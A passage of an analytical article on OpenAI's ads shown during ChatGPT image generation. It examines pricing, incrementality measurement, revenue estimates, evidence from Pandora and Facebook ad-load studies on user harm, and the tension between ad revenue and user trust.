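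Some clicks will be mistakes. A user who taps the photograph in an ad because it looks like a preview of the image they requested could cost the advertiser several dollars. OpenAI charges only for "valid" clicks, but it hasn't explained whether mistaken clicks count as valid.

People who revise a picture several times may see the same advertiser repeatedly. In November, OpenAI added the cost of reaching 1,000 different people to its reports. At a CPM of $10, an advertiser whose ad appears five times to each person pays $50 to reach 1,000 people. Repetition can help people remember a brand, but an advertiser looking for new customers may prefer to show its ad once to five times as many people.

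The placement therefore seems better suited to making a product familiar than to selling it the same day. That limits demand, because most ChatGPT campaigns now pay for clicks or aim for an outcome beyond the click.

### How the price of ChatGPT ads has fallen

The first ads cost about $60 per thousand impressions. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launches ChatGPT ads at premium TV prices* compared this with television spots during NFL games and put typical online rates in the low single digits. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* reported that OpenAI also asked some marketers to commit at least $200,000.

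Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’* reported that advertisers were paying between $25 and $45 by April. It linked the range to a drop in the minimum commitment from $250,000 to $50,000, which let in advertisers willing to pay different amounts. Competing bids couldn't explain the range because ChatGPT had no live auction yet.

Digiday also mentioned an Ad Age report of prices as low as $15. After a pitch deck from the advertising-technology company StackAdapt leaked, an OpenAI spokesperson said lower prices were possible in some cases but advertisers couldn't select a $15 CPM, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad strategy comes into focus in leaked StackAdapt pitch deck*.

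Some advertisers could pay by the click from April, a few weeks before OpenAI announced the option publicly. They could bid between $3 and $5. OpenAI still recommended that range in its introduction for advertisers in November, but as a starting point for the maximum bid. Advertisers can pay less than their maximum bid, so the price of a click may have changed even though the range hasn't.

Advertising in ChatGPT has become easier for smaller businesses. OpenAI dropped its $50,000 minimum when it opened Ads Manager in May, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* Criteo, an advertising-technology company that sells ChatGPT ads, later cut its minimum from $50,000 to $10,000, according to AdExchanger's *Cheaper ChatGPT Ads, Same Black Box; Google’s New AI Search Analytics*.

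In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported further price cuts. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT pubblicità* interpreted them as an attempt to win small and medium-sized businesses, but gave no figures. So the $60 price is a poor guide to what an ad during image generation would cost now.

### Attribution and incrementality

An advertiser deciding what to pay needs to know an ad's incrementality, which is the number of sales that would not have happened without it. Attribution is easier to measure, but it only counts the buyers who saw or clicked the ad before they bought.

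Suppose a picnic shop spends $2,000 on ChatGPT ads, and 100 people click on one and then buy a picnic set. Attribution credits the ads with all 100 sales, at an advertising cost of $20 per sale. If 60 of those people would have bought the set anyway, the ads caused only 40 sales, at a cost of $50 per sale.

Attribution depends on matching ads with purchases. A shop can use OpenAI's tracking code as well as the Conversions API, which lets the shop's servers report purchases to OpenAI. Outside companies such as Triple Whale and AppsFlyer help advertisers compare their ChatGPT ads with their ads elsewhere.

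Attribution based on clicks can also credit an ad with too few sales. Someone might notice the picnic set while waiting for an image, then search for the shop that evening and buy the set through a search ad. The search ad would get the credit. This error could be especially common with ads during image generation, because users can't go back and click on an ad that has disappeared.

A geographic experiment measures incrementality without tracking individual people. The picnic shop could divide 40 cities at random into two groups of 20 and advertise in only one group for four weeks:

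| Group of cities | Sales in the four weeks before | Sales during the test |
|---|---|---|
| With ads | $500,000 | $560,000 |
| Without ads | $500,000 | $530,000 |

Sales rose by $30,000 in the cities without ads, perhaps because the weather improved. The same rise would probably have happened in the other cities, so the ads account for only the remaining $30,000 there. Attribution might have credited the ads with $50,000, because it would count sales to people who were going to buy anyway.

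The result means little if sales in the two groups often differ by $30,000 by chance. The shop can reduce this problem by using more cities, running the test longer or spending enough on ads to produce a larger effect.

Testing ads during image generation on their own would be harder. Both groups of cities would need the same standard ads, and only one group would also get the new ads. Advertisers have no announced way to choose the placement, so OpenAI would have to set up the test. If the new ads made up only a little of the shop's advertising, their effect would be small, and ordinary changes in sales could easily hide it.

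OpenAI is in the early stages of work on geographic experiments with the measurement companies Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. It is also working with the research companies Kantar and Cint to test ways of measuring how ads affect people's view of a brand, according to Marketing Brew. Such a test typically compares survey answers from people who saw an ad with those from similar people who didn't. It would suit the new format well, since a picture may make a brand more familiar even if few people click.

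### The early results

When OpenAI announced the format on 5 October, it also cited results from three advertisers, each measured by a different company. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* lists them:

| Advertiser | Result | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| WeightWatchers | Attributed cost per acquisition 15.3% below its paid-search benchmark | How many customers would have joined anyway |
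| Dose, a wellness brand | 67% of incremental purchases came from new customers | How many extra purchases there were, and what each cost |
| Portland Leather | 93% of visitors from ChatGPT ads were new | How many of them bought anything |

The WeightWatchers result is based on attribution. If a customer from paid search cost $100, one from ChatGPT cost $84.70. The paid search figure is an average across the company's search campaigns, so some of them may have been cheaper than ChatGPT.

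The best evidence that ChatGPT ads can cause sales comes from Dose, for which WorkMagic found a statistically significant increase in purchases. The 67% figure is the share of those extra purchases made by new customers, not the size of the increase. It would be the same whether new customers made 20 of 30 extra purchases or 2,000 of 3,000.

Triple Whale's figure for Portland Leather shows that the ads brought in visitors the shop hadn't recorded before. This is useful to a company looking for new customers, but a new visitor may leave without buying.

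Advertisers cannot tell from any of these results how ads shown during image generation perform. OpenAI published them before it began testing the format, so they must come from other ChatGPT ads. They also measure different things, and Search Engine Journal warned advertisers not to use them as general benchmarks.

OpenAI chose which results to publish, and other advertisers have been less pleased. In August, it cited an online retailer whose sales from the ads over 28 days were three times what it spent on them. Even that return may be unprofitable, because a retailer that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods would get back only 90 cents for every dollar spent on ads. Days earlier, agencies had complained on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Ben Kahan of the agency Brainlabs compared buying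 the ads to "putting money into a black box", although he found Criteo's service for buying them compelling.

### How much could the ads earn?

OpenAI's revenue from the placement depends on three numbers:

Revenue = eligible images × share that get an ad × CPM ÷ 1,000

An image counts as eligible for an ad here if an adult on the Free or Go plan requested it in the United States and the conversation passed the guardrails. If half of 1 million eligible images get an ad at a CPM of $10, OpenAI earns $5,000, or half a cent per eligible image.

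Both the half and the $10 are assumptions. A CPM of $10 seems reasonable for a placement with weaker buying intent, since it is above typical online rates but below the lowest price reported for ChatGPT in spring. An advertiser paying $4 per click would pay the same amount if one impression in 400 led to a click. If weaker intent cut the price per click to $1, it would take one click per 100 impressions.

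At $10 per thousand impressions, OpenAI would need 10 billion impressions a year, or about 27 million a day, to earn $100 million a year. If half of eligible images get an ad, it would need about 55 million eligible images a day.

That is about 13% of the roughly 430 million images that people make with OpenAI's models each day, according to the latest published count. Nobody outside the company knows whether that many are eligible. Some requests may also produce several images during one wait, which would leave fewer chances to show an ad than there are images.

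Three sets of assumptions show how much the answer can vary. Only the daily number of images comes from a published count:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images a day | 430 million | 430 million | 430 million |
| Share that are eligible | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Share of eligible images that get an ad | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| CPM | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| Revenue a year | $10 million | $78 million | $350 million |

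The middle column would apply if, for example, 15% of images came from the United States and two-thirds of those were eligible. The high column would apply only if several favourable conditions held at once, including a price that advertisers may be unwilling to pay for this audience.

Expanding to other countries would matter more than small changes in price. If 60% of all images became eligible, the middle estimate would rise to about $470 million, though prices would probably be lower in many of the new markets.

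The ads might also persuade some people to pay for Plus. One new subscriber at $20 a month brings in the same revenue as 4,000 eligible images at half a cent each. OpenAI hasn't published how much an image costs to make, so it's unclear how much of that the ads would cover.

### Filling the space

The share of images that get an ad depends on whether OpenAI can find enough suitable advertisers. In spring, four of seven advertising executives told Digiday that ChatGPT was showing more of their ads, so they were spending more. One agency that had taken part from the start called the original minimum commitments "smoke and mirrors in hindsight", because ChatGPT never had enough space for that much advertising.

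By November, OpenAI had signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill ad space it couldn't sell itself. Space can go unsold even when some advertisers can't find enough of the kind they want. A shoe company may find too few conversations about shoes, while thousands of conversations about other subjects have no suitable ad. Image generation could add a lot of space that is hard to sell, since many image requests don't suggest anything to buy.

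Magnite and PubMatic still handle a modest amount of ChatGPT advertising, but people familiar with their deals with OpenAI expect it to grow as the technical work progresses, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI hasn't said whether the deals cover ads during image generation.

The arrangement may not last. AdExchanger's *OpenAI May Not Be So Open For Long* points out that YouTube and other large platforms let outside companies into their advertising businesses early on, then shut them out.

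### How this compares with OpenAI's ad revenue

On 31 August, OpenAI announced that its ads had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, traces this to a Digiday calculation that multiplied monthly revenue of roughly $83 million by 12. OpenAI didn't publish the monthly figure, and it had not yet earned $1 billion from ads when it made the announcement.

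The middle estimate of $78 million a year for ads during image generation is about 8% of the August run rate for ad revenue. Even $100 million would be 4% of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI aimed to earn from ads in 2026, and 0.1% of its $100 billion goal for 2030. Axios reported both targets.

The research firm EMARKETER forecast this summer that OpenAI would fall roughly 90% short of its 2026 target, which implies about $250 million. Digiday's *OpenAI is already building the org chart of a mature ad business* noted that the forecast covers only the United States, while the target is for the whole business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026) reported that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

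A rough calculation suggests a worldwide total between the forecast and the target. If monthly revenue rose steadily from nothing in February to $83 million at the end of August and then stayed there, OpenAI would earn about $600 million in 2026. If it kept rising and doubled by the end of December, the total would be nearly $800 million. To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI would need about $550 million a month from September to December, six to seven times the August pace.

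PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) nevertheless cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on track for $2.5 billion in "booked" ad revenue for the year. Bookings can include money advertisers have committed but not yet spent, which might explain part of the gap.

OpenAI has filed to go public, and its executives have stopped discussing such figures. When AdExchanger's editor-in-chief asked Colleen Coulter whether the $100 billion goal was real, she said she couldn't answer because of the filing. OpenAI's financial statements may eventually show how much it earns from advertising, but probably not how much of that comes from ads during image generation.

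## What do the ads cost users, and are more likely to follow?

OpenAI hasn't published any measure of how ads during image generation affect users. Experiments on other services suggest that ads reduce use a little and that the full effect can take more than a year to appear. More ads in ChatGPT are very likely, because OpenAI plans to try further formats and none of its principles limits how many ads it can show.

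### What happened when Pandora changed its ad load

The music service Pandora interrupts songs with audio ads for listeners who don't pay. From June 2014 to April 2016, it gave groups of listeners different amounts of advertising and kept each person in the same group throughout. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million people.

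Nine groups of about 1.8 million listeners each had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A larger control group kept Pandora's usual schedule. The planned schedules ranged from 3 to 12 ads an hour, but the actual averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 because Pandora couldn't always find a suitable ad and changed the schedule only in its mobile apps.

By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. The total number of ads mattered most, although listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks to long, rare ones. Only 18% of the drop came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all.

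After a month or two, the loss was about a third of its eventual size, and it kept growing for at least a year. In the same experiment, more ads led more people to buy Pandora's $4.99 ad-free subscription. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which subscriptions settled in less than six months but listening again took more than a year. A company that increases its advertising may therefore see the extra subscriptions well before it sees the full loss of use.

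### What happened when Facebook removed ads

In 2013, Facebook began keeping ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group to study whether ads make Facebook less valuable to people (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). In spring 2022, they surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries, some who saw ads and some who didn't.

The researchers offered each person a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month. Some of the people who accepted would later get the chance to do it for real money, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers estimated that half of the users with ads would accept $31.04 and half of the users without ads would accept $31.95, a difference that was not statistically significant.

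The ads could still have cost users something. Within the margin of error, they could have lowered Facebook's value to users by as much as $3.06 a month or raised it by as much as $1.25. Facebook's average worldwide revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month, so the ads could have cost a typical user almost as much as Facebook earned per user.

Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The survey also couldn't reach people who had already left Facebook because of the ads. Probably few had, since users who saw ads had on average been on Facebook slightly longer than users who didn't.

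### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies agree that people use a service less when it has ads. Facebook users with ads spent 9.4% less time there than users without. The studies seem to conflict because only the Facebook study also measured how much people valued the service.

A drop in the time people spend on a service is an imperfect measure of harm to them. Someone who sees an ad for a tent, leaves Facebook to buy it and enjoys using it has spent less time on Facebook but may be better off. Goli and colleagues also cite a study in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads were informative. The extra Pandora subscriptions are clearer evidence of harm, since people paid to get rid of the ads.

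The ads also work differently. Pandora stops the music, so the listener has to wait, whereas a Facebook user can scroll past an ad. An ad during image generation is closer to Facebook's, because the user can look away and the ad doesn't lengthen the wait. Unlike a Facebook ad, it also doesn't take the place of a friend's post. Each showing should therefore harm the user less than an ad on either service. The remaining harms are irritation, distraction and perhaps some loss of trust, and measuring only minutes of use could miss all of them.

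Pandora's experience is most useful as a guide to measuring the effect. People who dislike the ads will probably wait for the picture they asked for, then return less often in later months. By early December 2026, the image ad test had run for less than two months, so even a careful comparison might have detected only a third of the eventual effect.

OpenAI could copy Facebook by showing no ads during image generation to a random group of Free users for at least a year, without reducing the number of images they can make. It could then compare how often users with and without the ads came back, and how much they would have to be paid to give up ChatGPT for a month.

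### What OpenAI has disclosed about trust and use

On 26 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the first ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates, meaning few people closed the ads. According to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI said at Cannes in June that the dismissal rate had halved since launch and that ads hadn't measurably changed how people used the app. On 31 August, OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong".

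OpenAI gave no figures with these statements. A dismissal rate that halved could have fallen from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. OpenAI also hasn't explained how it measures trust, or whether it compares people who see ads with a random group who don't.

Comparing random groups matters because ordinary usage data can mislead. Pandora's experiment showed that more ads increased subscriptions. But when Goli and colleagues ignored the random groups and looked only at who happened to get more ads, ads appeared to reduce subscriptions.

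The lower dismissal rate could mean that ads had become more relevant, or that people had learned to ignore them. The rate would be even less informative for ads during image generation, because they disappear by themselves, so people have little reason to close them. All three statements also predate the test of these ads.

### What people say about ads in chatbots

Ipsos surveyed 1,085 US adults on 27 and 28 January 2026, shortly before the first ads appeared, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI search results*. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reports that 63% agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 24% disagreed. Only 36% thought ads would make buying things simpler.

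Other surveys found similar doubts. A pollster reported in Fortune (2026) that nearly half of consumers believed ads would undermine a chatbot's credibility, while 26% found AI ads helpful. In a January survey by Mod7 Research Strategy, 46% of US users of AI assistants resisted both AI advertising and AI shopping agents, according to EMARKETER's *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike*.

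Yet in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 people who use AI to answer questions said they would keep using free versions with ads. Among recent AI users in Britain, YouGov found that 21% were open to ads if the tool stayed free, 45% said it would depend on how intrusive the ads were, and 21% preferred a paid or limited version without ads.

These answers are compatible, because people can trust a chatbot less and still use it when it's free, so steady usage figures wouldn't prove that trust is intact. People who lose trust in ChatGPT might first change what they use it for. For example, someone might keep making birthday cards with it but stop asking it which pram to buy.

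None of these surveys asked about ads during image generation, and only a few people have publicly reacted to such ads. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is taking ads into image generation* said the plan "makes me wince", because its writer dislikes ads in a place where they go to think, but welcomed outside checks on the guardrails. The user who received the pet-food ad in November complained only that it was irrelevant.

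### Will revenue override the principles?

Before OpenAI sold any ads, Sam Altman called them a last resort and said in 2024 that he disliked them in general, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman called ad-supported AI "uniquely unsettling"*. He didn't rule them out, so OpenAI didn't break a promise by introducing them.

OpenAI now presents advertising as part of its mission. Benji Shomair, its vice president of monetisation, told an industry conference that bringing AI to everyone "actually requires [us] to build an ad business", because far more people need to use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. According to AdExchanger, he said OpenAI puts user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last, and has turned down requests from partners. Samantha Jacobson said at Advertising Week that OpenAI would protect trust even if this cost it revenue.

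Digiday replied that other platforms had made similar pledges. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over its privacy promises. Data on up to 87 million of its users later reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook in 2019. Google went public under the motto "Don't be evil", and US judges have since ruled that it illegally monopolised search and advertising technology. These cases are a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's promises alone, though they don't show that it will break them.

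Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in the week the first ads appeared. In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next, she wrote that she didn't consider ads unethical and that the first ones would probably follow the rules. But she worried that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to override those rules later. She also wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. She warned that ads built on these conversations could manipulate them.

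OpenAI's answer on access has real force, and Hitzig accepts that ads can help people who can't pay. But she argues that there are other ways to keep AI widely available:

- Businesses that use AI for work people used to do could pay a surcharge to fund free access.
- An independent board, including representatives of users, could have binding power over which conversations OpenAI may use for ads.
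- A trust or cooperative could control users' data, with a legal duty to act in their interests.

A surcharge would be hard for one company to introduce alone, since its business customers could move to a rival without one. The board is more practical because OpenAI could keep its advertising income and still give outsiders the power to enforce its promises.

Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubts that better ad formats can resolve the conflict between user trust and advertiser value. In Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format*, he called them "often incompatible" goals for a system that gives advice. During image generation, for example, a larger heading above the ad could prevent mistaken clicks but also reduce OpenAI's revenue.

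The best reply is that losing users' trust would hurt OpenAI's business. Nate Elliott, an analyst at EMARKETER, pointed out in Digiday's *As ChatGPT’s growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* that many Americans use AI so casually that they could easily switch to Gemini or Claude. OpenAI has also shown some restraint by refusing to report users' prompts to advertisers.

The threat of losing users may not do much to restrain a company from adding ads. On Pandora, one more ad per hour, an increase of about 28%, reduced listening by about 2%. Pandora could therefore play about 25% more ads in total (1.28 × 0.98 ≈ 1.25). Unless the price of an ad fell by a fifth or more, the extra ads would bring in more money, even though listeners liked the service less. OpenAI could face the same tradeoff every time it considers another ad.

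Hitzig and Frank therefore have the stronger argument about incentives. There is no public evidence so far that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI can show many more ads without breaking its promise that they won't. The only principle that might prevent this is its pledge to put trust ahead of revenue, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI honors that pledge without the figures it keeps private.

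### Which ads could come next?

In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, and in October it said again that it would try more ad formats. It gave no dates and didn't say which formats it meant. More native ads would fit more closely into what the user is doing, so they could be harder to recognise.

In June, Digiday found three OpenAI job listings for engineers to build ad formats, including text, image, video, native, conversational and interactive ads. Companies don't always release what they hire people to build, but OpenAI has since introduced the visual ad format and Sponsored Business Agents, which let users chat with an advertiser's AI agent. In November, it made these agents available to eligible businesses outside the United States, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

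| Possible change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chatting with an advertiser's agent | Released |
| Several ads in one response | In testing |
| More formats, type not specified | Announced |
| Video ads | Inferred from job listings |
| Ads during other waits | Speculation |

A 15-second video ad would fit into a 20-second wait for an image. But if the image were ready after ten seconds, OpenAI would have to cut the ad short or hold back the image, so video ads would strengthen its incentive to keep image generation slow.

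If the image ads make money and few people complain, an obvious next step would be to show ads during other waits, such as while ChatGPT researches a long report. But people are more likely to do something else during a task that takes several minutes, so fewer would see the ads.

Marketing Brew reported in October that OpenAI was already showing more ads in ChatGPT, testing several placements in some responses and accepting advertisers from more regulated industries.

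OpenAI could also expand its ad business without showing more ads to the people who already see them. In the United States, only 43.4% of users eligible for ads were seeing any, according to Similarweb and Graphite data in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. The same article cites a New Street Research forecast that the share of chats carrying ads will rise from 20% in 2026 to 28% in 2030, while commercial chats grow more than eightfold, from 45.9 billion to nearly 380 billion a year. On this forecast, most of the growth would come from people using ChatGPT more, although each chat with ads could also contain more of them.

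More ad formats need not be worse for users. Elliott criticised OpenAI in June for launching a single format worldwide without knowing whether it was best for advertisers or users. Testing alternatives could show which ads people find useful and which they merely tolerate. Users would benefit only if OpenAI were willing to drop a format that made money but people disliked.
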